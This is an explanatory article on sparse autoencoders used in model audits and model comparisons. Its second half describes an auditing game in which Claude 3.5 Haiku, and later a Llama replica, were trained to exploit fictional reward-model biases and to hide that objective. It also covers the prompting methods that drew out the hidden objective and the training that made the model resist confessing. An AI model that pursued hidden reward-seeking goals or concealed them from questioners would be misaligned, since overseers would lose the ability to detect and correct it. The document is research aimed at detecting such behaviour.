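# Sparse autoencoders as a source of hypotheses in model audits and model comparisons

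## How a sparse autoencoder produces hypotheses, and why some say that is its best use

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the inner workings of a larger one, usually a language model, to split them into parts a person can understand. It is a tool for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, and language-model researchers adopted it widely from 2023. By 2025 its record was mixed, and simpler methods mostly did as well or better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. Some researchers then proposed using SAEs to generate hypotheses. An SAE produces a list of thousands of candidate concepts without anyone choosing them beforehand, so it might point to facts about a model or a body of text that nobody had thought to look for.

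### From activations to features

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of D numbers for every token, where D is typically a few thousand. This list is called the activation, written x. It carries a good deal of information. For example, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) recount in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that a simple linear function of the activation can recover a word's part of speech. But to find that function, someone must first choose the property and supply labelled examples of it.

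An SAE needs no labels. It rewrites x as a longer list z with M entries, almost all of them zero. An encoder turns x into z, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the matrices W and the vectors b. ReLU is the operation that sets negative numbers to zero, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. In one common version, training minimises this loss:

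L = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the entries of z, and λ sets how heavily they are penalized. Because M is usually larger than D, a network without the second term could simply copy x and learn nothing of interest. The penalty pushes the network to use few nonzero entries. A popular alternative, the top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries for each token. Both versions are based on the assumption that any one sentence involves only a few of the many concepts found in a large body of text.

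Each of the M entries is a feature (papers often write "latent"). If d₁ is the first column of W_dec, d₂ the second and so on, the decoder's equation becomes

x̂ = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

so the SAE accounts for each activation as a sum of a few fixed directions, with the entries of z as the amounts. The full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary.

Since a feature is also a direction, researchers can add it to a model's activations while the model is writing to see what changes, a technique called steering. In 2024 the AI company Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its chatbots, and the chatbot brought up the bridge in its answers. Steering helps check a feature's supposed meaning because it shows how the feature affects the model's output, which adds to the evidence from the texts that activate it.

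### How features get their names

Training produces directions without names, so a researcher names a feature by gathering the passages on which its value is highest and looking for what they share. Because there are thousands of features, a language model usually does this reading. The researcher shows it some passages where the feature is strongly active and some where it is not, and asks what concept sets the first group apart. Peng and colleagues describe a dictionary for news headlines in which one feature was most active on headlines about clergy marching in Baltimore, people in Mexico taking to the streets, and the value of silence as a form of protest. The feature was named "protests or actions of dissent".

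Such a name is a guess. The usual check is to give a language model only the name, ask it to mark which new passages contain the concept, and compare its marks with the feature's actual values. There is no settled way to choose the passages. A vague name can still be enough to tell passages where the feature is most active from random ones, and the problem with an overly narrow name shows up in passages where the feature is moderately active. Average scores can also mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, pointed out in 2025 that if every feature counted equally, a dictionary could score very well even though almost all its features were easy to interpret but rarely active, and a few uninterpretable ones did most of the reconstruction. They recommended weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

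### Why not read the neurons directly?

Each layer of a model already contains a block of neurons, each of which produces one number per token, and naming those neurons would be less work than training a second network. Researchers turned away from neurons because many of them seemed to respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The favoured explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads its concepts across overlapping sets of neurons, and if that is right, an SAE separates the concepts again.

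In October 2026 Nick Cammarata disputed much of this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to find the early evidence for mixed neurons but now thinks that he and others misread it. The cat-and-car neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting (2026). For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative values, taken separately) have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He offers his new estimate as a rough guide and warns that it depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single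 job. In the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center puts researchers' understanding of the inner workings of top models below 0.01%.

Anthropic's own follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), made a narrower measurement, of what each neuron adds to the model's output. Most earlier work had looked at what makes the neuron active. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with a neuron becoming active on quite unrelated texts. One neuron in the paper adds the name John both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel, although the inputs have little in common.

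The number of neurons a model uses per token is a separate difficulty. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert blocks of one Qwen model raised its prediction loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same 2.9% allowance to 23 open models. Within each family of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. So even if single neurons are readable, an explanation of what the model does on any one token would still be very long.

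SAEs have no clear advantage in sparsity. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's. Shone and Dunlap's companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, adds that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. If these results hold up, an SAE provides one of several possible lists of readable parts, and training an SAE is justified only if its list is better than the others.

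### From a feature to a finding

Suppose someone wants to know how the answers of two chatbots differ. They run both sets of answers through a model with an SAE attached and record which features are active in each answer. This model is called a reader model if it did not write the answers itself. They then compute a contrast for each feature, for example the share of the first chatbot's answers in which it is active minus the share of the second's. Sorting by that difference puts the most promising features at the top. Other contrasts compare the same model before and after fine-tuning, or headlines that drew many clicks with headlines that drew few. A crosscoder, an SAE variant that learns one dictionary for two models at once, makes the comparison part of training.

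The investigator then names the top features and turns each name into a hypothesis that could be false. For example, the measurement "feature 9,201 is more active" might become the hypothesis "the first chatbot offers more warnings than the second." The investigator can test this without the SAE by collecting new answers, hiding which chatbot wrote them, and having people or a language model count the warnings. Testing without the SAE matters because a feature can really differ between the two sets and still be misnamed.

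Fresh data matter for a second reason, which is the sheer number of features. Take an invented case in which the dictionary has 16,384 features and the two sets of answers come from the same chatbot, so that nothing differs. The investigator tests each feature and keeps those with p below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would give so large a difference less than one time in twenty. The expected number of false positives is

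16,384 × 0.05 ≈ 819

Every one of the 819 would come with its most active passages and a plausible name. (Features overlap in meaning, so the tests are not independent. That leaves the expected number unchanged but lets the actual count swing widely from one comparison to the next.)

Most of the features on the investigator's list can be false positives even when some features truly differ. If 100 features truly differ and the test detects 80 of them, the other 16,284 still produce about 814 false positives, so roughly one in eleven of the listed features truly differs.

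The crudest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05 / 16,384, or about 0.000003, which keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5% but also excludes many weak but real differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the features kept. Another option is a held-out test, in which the investigator writes a hypothesis for each of the top 20 features and tests only those on new answers. If nothing differs, about one of the 20 will pass at 0.05 by luck, and dividing the threshold by 20 prevents most of these false positives. Held-out data also correct for overestimated differences, since a feature that ranked first out of 16,384 probably owes part of its lead to chance. Only new data guard against the selection that occurs when an investigator reads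 through the feature names and writes up the most striking one, because none of the formulas accounts for it.

### The negative result at Google DeepMind

Much of the case for using SAEs this way comes from their failure at another task. In 2025 Smith and colleagues reported a test of whether SAEs could help detect harmful user requests from a model's activations, a task that people outside interpretability care about. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. Although they did not expect an SAE to beat a probe on familiar data, they hoped that a classifier built on a few readable features would pick up fewer accidental patterns and so work better on kinds of prompt not seen in training.

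They worked at layer 20 of the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench collection with ordinary instructions from Alpaca. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to stop a model from refusing, and added innocent look-alikes, such as a request to count the words in a harmful sentence. For the test on unfamiliar data, they used other collections, two jailbreaks absent from the training set and two new ways of turning a harmful text into an innocent request. There were 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 in the unfamiliar set.

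The linear probes were nearly perfect, including on the unfamiliar set. Classifiers that used a single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 features fit the training data and did well on similar prompts but worse on unfamiliar ones, the reverse of what the team had hoped. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ also did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on x, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information needed for the task. The team announced that it would make basic SAE research a lower priority but keep SAEs as one tool among others.

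Two other evaluations from the same year had similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They found no way of adding SAEs to a set of standard classifiers that consistently improved the results. The other evaluation, Wu and colleagues' benchmark AxBench, used 500 concepts. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an SAE did, and both prompting and fine-tuning worked better than SAE features for steering.

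SAEs did help in one part of the DeepMind work. Early on, the team looked at which features best separated harmful from harmless requests and found that one of the best appeared to stand for question marks. The harmful requests were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and other formatting differences before running the comparison, and they acknowledge that doing so helped the linear probes too.

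### The argument for discovery

Peng and colleagues distinguish the failures, where the concept is an input, from the successes, where it is an output. In the failures, someone names a concept, such as "harmful intent" or "Golden Gate Bridge", and the method has to detect or produce it. In the successes, the researcher asks which concepts predict clicks, or which ones a model represents halfway through a poem, without knowing the answer in advance. They argue that SAEs are weak at acting on known concepts and strong at discovering unknown ones. The version on the programme of ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, makes the same claim under the shorter title *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*.

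Some argue that SAEs are best used to produce hypotheses because they supply a list of candidate concepts, which linear probes and steering prompts do not. SAEs have less to offer in classification and steering. A reconstruction cannot hold more information about a token than the activation it came from, so a classifier on the raw activation has an advantage. Prompting is hard to beat for steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Errors also do less harm in discovery. A feature that misses half the texts containing its concept is a poor detector, but it can still suggest a true hypothesis, and a later test will show whether the hypothesis is false.

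Proponents first cite work by Movva and colleagues from March 2025. They trained an SAE on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent whole texts) of news headlines, picked the features that predicted engagement, named them, and tested statements of the form "headlines that contain this concept receive more engagement". The method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting word sequences, and human raters judged its hypotheses more helpful. Selecting from the raw embeddings without an SAE also did worse. In a second example, Tjuatja and Neubig used an SAE-based method to compare two OLMo2 models and found that the larger one was better at predicting archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would", a difference that hardly anyone would have listed beforehand. In a third, Lindsey and colleagues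 at Anthropic used a close relative of the SAE to study a model writing a rhyming couplet. They found that a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line ending in that word, and confirmed by intervening on the model that it was planning the rhyme.

The headline study is the main evidence for this view, because it compared the SAE with other open-ended methods. The same five people wrote the study and the position paper. Their SAE took embeddings of texts as input, so the study shows that SAEs can find patterns in text but leaves open whether they can find secrets inside models. Prompting a language model, a competing method, improves with each generation of models, so the SAE's lead in March 2025 may not have lasted.

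Testing an SAE's hypotheses can catch false leads, but not concepts the SAE missed. Such omissions may be common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four leading SAE designs in an artificial setting where the true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, although the reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a real language model, because its true features are unknown. Still, an investigator whose SAE turns up nothing has weak grounds for concluding that there was nothing to find.

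### What the probing tests did and did not show

Much of this disagreement had already appeared when Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind result, discussed it publicly with Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic. Nanda separated three hopes for SAEs: that they would find "unknown unknowns", represent concepts crisply, and break an activation down completely. He said that the first remained promising and that the probing work had tested the other two.

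Marks disagreed about what the experiment had tested. In his view, it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is a claim about classification in general. He said that even a perfect SAE, with a clean feature for every concept, might give classifiers that generalise no better than ordinary linear probes. Nanda answered that an SAE ought to be useful for tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He could have accepted a narrow loss, but he took the wide gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no such concept or because the SAE was bad at learning it. He added that this experiment was only part of the reason for his pessimism, which also came from other failed applications and known defects of SAEs.

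Marks seems right on the narrow point, since the probing result is not evidence against using SAEs to generate hypotheses. Nanda did not claim otherwise. He wrote that most of the good applications were in hypothesis generation and discovery, but he was unsure whether that justified making SAEs the centre of the field.

Marks also argued that when a simple method matches an SAE, the lesson depends on the method. Kantamneni and colleagues had used linear probes to find accidental patterns in datasets, by looking at the texts that scored highest on the probes. Marks counts that as another form of interpretability, so he thinks the result weakens the case for SAEs in particular. In an auditing game he had helped run, semantic search (finding texts by closeness of meaning) was a good alternative to the SAE. Semantic search uses no model internals, so Marks concluded that the task had needed interpretability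 less than he had thought.

He did not rest his own case for interpretability mainly on discovery, either. He put perhaps 35% of its expected value there. More of it, he thought, lies in overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolate the part one is worried about. His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies on gender to do so. Once somebody knows about the problem, SAE features make it possible to remove the reliance on gender without any examples labelled by gender. That is acting on a known concept, the very use that Peng and colleagues advise against, though in a setting where the usual rivals lack the data they need. (Marks conceded that simply deleting gendered words had since turned out to work well on this task.)

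Another participant in the discussion compared SAEs to clustering, a family of methods that group unlabeled data. Both can suggest hypotheses. The participant thought it was still unclear whether SAEs suggest better ones than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor compute-intensive training beforehand. Marks agreed with most of this and said he had been treating SAEs as a fancy form of clustering all along.

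A report that an SAE discovered something raises three questions. Was the finding new to the investigators and to whoever chose which features they would look at? Did anyone confirm it independently, with new data or an experiment that does not rely on the feature or its name? Did another method, given a fair try at the same task, also find it? For the question-mark feature, the answer to the first two is yes. The DeepMind team had not known that only their harmless examples contained questions, and inspecting the data confirmed it. On the third, they doubted that they would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand, but thought that the simpler technique of Kantamneni and colleagues would probably have worked too.

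## The blind audit of a model trained to please its reward model

In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a flaw into a model, and other groups try to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game at Anthropic in 2025, and Marks brought it up in his discussion with Nanda. It suits the argument about discovery well because only the builders know the flaw at the start, so a correct finding is new to the auditors and easy to confirm. It remains an open question whether any of the auditors needed an SAE to find the flaw.

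### Building the model

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Reward models make systematic mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit them, for example by flattering the user.

The model in the game, a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, has an exaggerated form of this problem. It produces whatever it has learned that reward models rate highly, and does not admit this when asked. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses the model and describes its training in two stages. First, the builders trained it on text that included synthetic documents about a nonexistent research paper,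 attributed to a group at the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, some harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, and others that could hurt people, such as a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor. Then the builders used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences while concealing that it was doing so.

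*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025), which reused the documents, describes an entry on the list in which reward models supposedly give extremely low scores to answers acknowledging that flaws in RLHF might affect a model's behaviour. Hiding its objective is therefore another way for this model to pursue it.

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, estimates that all this took 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work, about 30% of which probably went into developing and testing the method of training on synthetic documents. He guesses that he could make another model of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months.

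### The five biases left out of training

If the second stage had covered all 52 biases, it would be hard to tell whether the model had one objective or 52 separate habits, because either would lead it to add chocolate to recipes. The remaining five biases help to distinguish these explanations, because the documents described them but the model was not trained to act on them. If it acts on them anyway, it is probably combining a fact from the documents (reward models score this highly) with a general aim (do what reward models score highly).

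Training a model on documents about a behaviour can be enough to make it show that behaviour, so the informative comparison is between the model after the documents and the same model after the second stage. Sheshadri and colleagues made this comparison on their copy of the organism, and the result depended on the training method. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers, the model acted on the untrained biases more often than it had after the documents alone. When they instead trained it to imitate the high-scoring answers, it did so less often than after the documents. They suspect that their filter let through some examples where an untrained bias could have applied but did not, and that imitating these taught the model to leave the bias out.

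Another test uses biases that do not appear in training. The researchers gave the model several news articles, one of which revealed a new preference, and then asked about an unrelated article. The preference belonged either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. A model that aims to please reward models should follow the preference more often when it is theirs. For the Haiku model, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the gap between the two cases grew by 11 percentage points over training. In their own copy it grew only a little, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. The evidence for a general objective is therefore stronger for the Haiku model than for the copy, but even with an 11-point increase, much of the behavior could still be habit.

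The distinction matters because an auditor must find the model's goal to win the game, and chocolate in the recipes is only a symptom of that goal.

### Three ways to the answer

Four teams of researchers investigated the model, and three found the objective. Training data, SAE features and unusual prompts all provided clues to it.

The training data seems to have mattered most. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that success at this task in earlier work relied crucially on access to it. Access helps because the synthetic documents come close to stating the answer. Marks lists this as one of the game's weaknesses, because an auditor who finds one of these documents, or gets the model to repeat its contents, immediately understands most of the answer. Semantic search makes the documents easy to find. Someone who has seen the model add chocolate to an omelette can search the training texts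 for passages about chocolate in recipes and find the Oxford paper. In a comment on Marks's post, Fabien Roger gave this search as his example of a tool that "obviously helps a ton".

The interpretability part of the audit used an SAE. One place to look for active features was the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model has not started its answer at that point, so a feature active there cannot be a reaction to the answer. The auditors' SAE had the synthetic documents in its training data, which mattered when researchers later tried to explain the SAE's success.

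Prompting also worked some of the time. The concealment training had applied to the model in its role as assistant, and two techniques got around it by having the model write other kinds of text. In user persona sampling, the researcher supplies the marker that opens the user's turn and lets the model write what the user would say. In third-person sampling, the model continues a plain text about an assistant with strange habits, starting from a phrase such as "The root cause of these behaviors is that". Sheshadri and colleagues give the original success rates as 1.2% of samples for user persona sampling and 11.4% for third-person sampling, counting a sample as a success if it revealed something about reward-model biases.

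Those rates are higher than they look, because sampling is cheap. If samples are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 reveals something is

1 − (1 − 0.012)⁵⁰ ≈ 45% for user persona sampling

1 − (1 − 0.114)⁵⁰ ≈ 99.8% for third-person sampling

Someone still has to read the samples and recognise the useful one. The third-person prompt that Sheshadri and colleagues show also mentions chocolate in recipes, so whoever wrote it must already have noticed a symptom.

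Three of the four teams won, which shows that people can solve the game but gives very little evidence of how much each tool contributed. Each team could play only once, since nobody can forget the answer and start again with different tools, and the teams also differed in skill.

### Agents take over from the teams

In July 2025 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic addressed this problem by giving the game to an auditing agent, a language model that investigates by itself. They could start many copies of the agent from the same point, change the tools between batches, and compare success rates. The agent could chat with the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one published example, the agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, then tested the hypothesis and confirmed it.

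A single agent solved the game in 13% of runs under conditions the team considered realistic. Agents tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, so the team ran many in parallel and had an outer loop combine their findings. This raised the success rate to 42%.

Some of that gain would be expected from more attempts alone. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). The outer loop's job was harder than this calculation assumes, because it had to settle on an answer without knowing which agent was right. Still, the 42% does not measure the skill of one investigator, and an audit that pools many agents costs many times as much as an audit with one.

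The team found that interpretability tools and semantic search over the training data were key to winning. Marks, describing the same comparison, writes that these two seemed to raise the success rate the most, and that this might be the strongest evidence so far of interpretability becoming useful for alignment, with caveats. He also says such a game is a fair test of tools for discovery because almost all the work in an audit goes into forming the right hypothesis, which is then relatively easy to confirm.

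His point about hypotheses also makes one of the caveats more serious. The team had only one good game of this kind, so they used it both to develop the agent and to evaluate it. They took steps against overfitting, but Marks calls the practice "obviously a massive no-no". A researcher who knows the answer can accidentally steer the agent towards it through the wording of a prompt or the design of a tool. When the hard part of the task is thinking of the right hypothesis, even a slight push towards it could help a lot. The 13% and 42% may therefore be too high. The comparison between tools is probably more reliable, though a tool tuned on this game would have an advantage over one that wasn't.

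The agents are also imperfect stand-ins for people. Anthropic reports that they sometimes struggled to keep track of a long investigation in ways that a person would not. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter on Marks's post, thought that a tool might greatly help an agent by reducing the effort or attention it needs, whereas people could get the same result by working harder. Roger objected to using average success rates at all. He expects most techniques to succeed nearly always or nearly never on a given model, and he cares much less about a tool that moves an agent from 50% to 60% than about one that clearly solves the audit. Marks takes the intermediate scores more seriously. By Roger's standard, semantic search is the baseline in this game, and an SAE would have to do something that searching the data cannot.

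### Was the SAE searching the training data?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that, in the agent experiments, the agents could succeed when their SAE had been trained on the same data as the model, including the synthetic documents, but failed when it had been trained on a corpus without those documents. They therefore worry that the SAE may have been an elaborate form of semantic search for incriminating data. They also worry that SAEs may miss concepts that are rare in their training data, or that a model infers from hints scattered over many documents.

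An auditor who finds a feature active during a strange answer will look up the passages that activate it most. If the corpus includes the synthetic documents, the top passages for a reward-model feature will probably be about the Oxford paper and so lead the auditor to the document that explains the answer. Semantic search can also find that document from the strange answer, and it doesn't require training a sparse autoencoder first.

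However, semantic search requires the auditor to write a query, whereas an SAE uses the model's activation as the query, so an auditor who has never thought about reward models can still end up reading about them. Peng and colleagues claim this advantage for SAEs in general. It probably helped little in this game, because the model shows its odd habits in ordinary conversation and any one of them makes a good query. It would help more with a model whose behaviour offered no such clues.

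The way SAEs learn may explain the failure without the documents. An SAE tends to learn a separate feature for a concept that thousands of documents repeat, because that feature lowers the reconstruction error on all of them. When a concept almost never occurs, a separate feature would barely reduce the total error, so the SAE will either spread the concept over other features or leave it in the reconstruction error, even if the model under audit represents it strongly.

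However, adding the documents changes which features the SAE learns and can also change which passages the auditor reads when naming them. An SAE with a good reward-model feature might be useless to an auditor who sees only ordinary text. An SAE without one might still look impressive if the auditor could read the synthetic documents beside a vaguely related feature. An experiment that varied the features and the passages separately would show which of the two the agents needed. If they needed only the passages, the SAE would be purely a search tool.

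Even so, the result makes the game much weaker evidence that SAEs can reveal secrets to someone who has only the model. An outside auditor with the weights but no training data would be in the position of the agents that failed. A developer is better off, because it has the data and can train an SAE on it. When the corpus is enormous, a tool that finds the documents connected with a puzzling behaviour may be well worth having, even if it is a kind of search.

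The agents failed to find the objective with one SAE, but the model's activations may still have contained traces of it. In a 2026 rerun by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a generically trained SAE again did not reliably help, but agents without access to the training data could find the objective by using a method that describes activations in words.

Semantic search also has a weakness, because it depends on the training data containing text about the objective. The builders gave this model its objective by writing documents about it. A model that picked up a bad goal during normal training might have learned it from rewards, with no text that states the goal. Searching the data would then be much harder, and so would training an SAE on it in the hope of finding a matching feature. Document-trained models may also be unusually easy to audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues,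 2026) found them easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of a behaviour.

### The open replication

Outside researchers could not examine the Haiku model, so in December 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues released a copy built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and its training data. They used the same synthetic documents but replaced the original fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with DPO. For each prompt, they sampled six answers and counted how many of the applicable biases each answer showed. They then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring answers to the two lowest. They held out five of the 51 biases they counted.

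The researchers then trained the model to resist questioning. A second language model devised ways to make it confess, sometimes with full knowledge of the biases and sometimes by writing the start of the model's answer. The researchers trained the model to prefer answers that revealed nothing, and confessions fell to almost zero.

This training also stopped the two prompting techniques from working. User persona sampling and third-person sampling had both revealed the objective at earlier stages, but each failed in all 100 attempts after the final stage. The training had covered only the assistant's answers, yet it also affected text that the model wrote in other roles. The 11.4% from the original game therefore depends as much on how thoroughly the builders had taught concealment as on the strength of the technique. A comparison between SAEs and prompting may give different results on another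 such model.

The replication also included a small test of an SAE that had not been trained on the synthetic documents. The company Goodfire had trained it on Llama's activations over a public collection of chats. The researchers added up each feature's activation on the assistant marker across the prompts in their training set and examined the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these, feature 30277, was active where the model acted on a bias in its answers, such as by writing needless decimal places, recommending films, quoting a country's population in brackets or urging people to vote. It was also active on the synthetic documents, including mentions of the Oxford study.

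That is more encouraging than the agents' failure. These habits have no topic in common, so a single feature active on all of them suggests a shared cause, and an auditor might notice this without any training documents. Searching the data for one habit at a time would show it less directly.

The feature's name would have helped less. On ordinary chats in the original Llama, the feature is active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry, and on discussions of machine learning. The researchers describe it as related to reinforcement learning, which is a generous reading of that mixture. An auditor who named it in the usual way, from the passages where it is most active, might well have written "technical content" and moved on to the next feature. The synthetic documents make its connection with reward models clear, but an auditor who had them would already know the answer.

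The researchers also knew what they were looking for when they picked this feature out of the 20. They did not run an auditing game on the new model, and they say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team uncover the objective.

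## The same audit repeated with activations described in words

Sheshadri and colleagues were unsure whether feature 30277 would have helped an auditor who did not already know the answer. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic tested this question more generally on the original Haiku model. They gave some auditing agents an SAE trained without the synthetic documents, and others a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a new tool that describes activations in English sentences. Agents with the NLA sometimes found the hidden objective without any access to training data. The SAE did not reliably help.

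### How an NLA works

An NLA is a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study, called the target. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, estimates the activation from that description alone. If its estimates are consistently closer to the activations than a fixed guess would be, the descriptions must carry information about the activations.

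Language models take in words, so the researchers needed a way to give the verbalizer an activation. Before its first layer, a model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers used a fixed prompt to ask for a description of a vector, and replaced one token's embedding in that prompt with the activation. The verbalizer outputs a description made up of four or five snippets of text. The reconstructor consists of the target's layers up to the one that produced the activation, followed by a linear step. It processes the description, and the linear step turns its activation at the last token into the rebuilt one.

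Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖x − R(t)‖²

Here x is the original activation, t is the verbalizer's description of it, and R(t) is the activation that the reconstructor builds from t. The researchers scale all activations to the same length beforehand, so only direction counts. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖x − m‖²)

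where m is the average activation. Always guessing m would give an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction would give 1. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average.

Training is unstable if the verbalizer and reconstructor both start as plain copies of the target, because the verbalizer has never been trained on activations in place of words and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began with a warm start. They cut off texts at random points, recorded the target's activation at the last token, and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would most likely be "thinking about" at that point to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce Claude's summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This typically brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4.

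After the warm start, the verbalizer is trained further with reinforcement learning. It writes descriptions, the reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each, and the verbalizer gets more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far from the way it wrote after the warm start. During this training, the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

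The warm start and the penalty matter because the loss rewards any text the reconstructor can decode, even if people can't read it. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into gibberish while the FVE went up.

Like an SAE, an NLA is unsupervised, since nobody has to label activations with what they contain. But an SAE's dictionary is fixed once training ends, and somebody then has to name its features, while an NLA can combine ordinary words into a description that no one prepared in advance. An NLA does receive slightly more outside guidance than an SAE, because Claude's guesses about what a model would be thinking shaped the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

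### The new audit

The researchers trained the SAE and the NLA at the same layer, just before the middle of the model, on generic data that did not include the documents about the Oxford study. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor, which had no information about the published auditing game. They gave the agents different subsets of tools, which included the SAE, the NLA, a search over training data and conversation with the target. Some agents could not search any data, some could search only the pretraining corpus, which contained the synthetic documents, and some could also search the data from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The results cannot be compared directly with the 13% and 42% from 2025 because the auditor and its software were new.

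Each agent had to report the root cause of the model's behaviour and as many resulting habits as it could find. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To win, an agent had to show that the target had learned about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon, not just list odd habits. It could do this by naming the Oxford study, finding training documents about the biases, or giving internal evidence that the model represented its own behaviour as a case of reward-model bias.

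Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added the option of internal evidence because they found that the 2025 grader gave it too little credit. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand, adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them, and then made no further changes. The added option is reasonable, but it probably favours the NLA. A description containing the words "known reward model biases" meets the requirement almost by itself, whereas an SAE feature meets it only if someone gives it a similar label.

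Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that in audits without training data, agents with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15% of the time. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE did not reliably raise the success rate in any configuration, with or without training data.

In a typical successful audit, the agent got the model to show one of its habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and then ran the NLA over the answer. In some of the descriptions, most often those at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the habit was identified as a known reward-model bias. Agents with an NLA were better at connecting a habit they had already seen with its cause, but they did not find significantly more habits than the other agents.

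### Why the SAE did not help

The SAE gave the agents features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but no feature for reward-model bias itself. The chocolate feature added little, because an agent could discover that bias by asking the model for a recipe.

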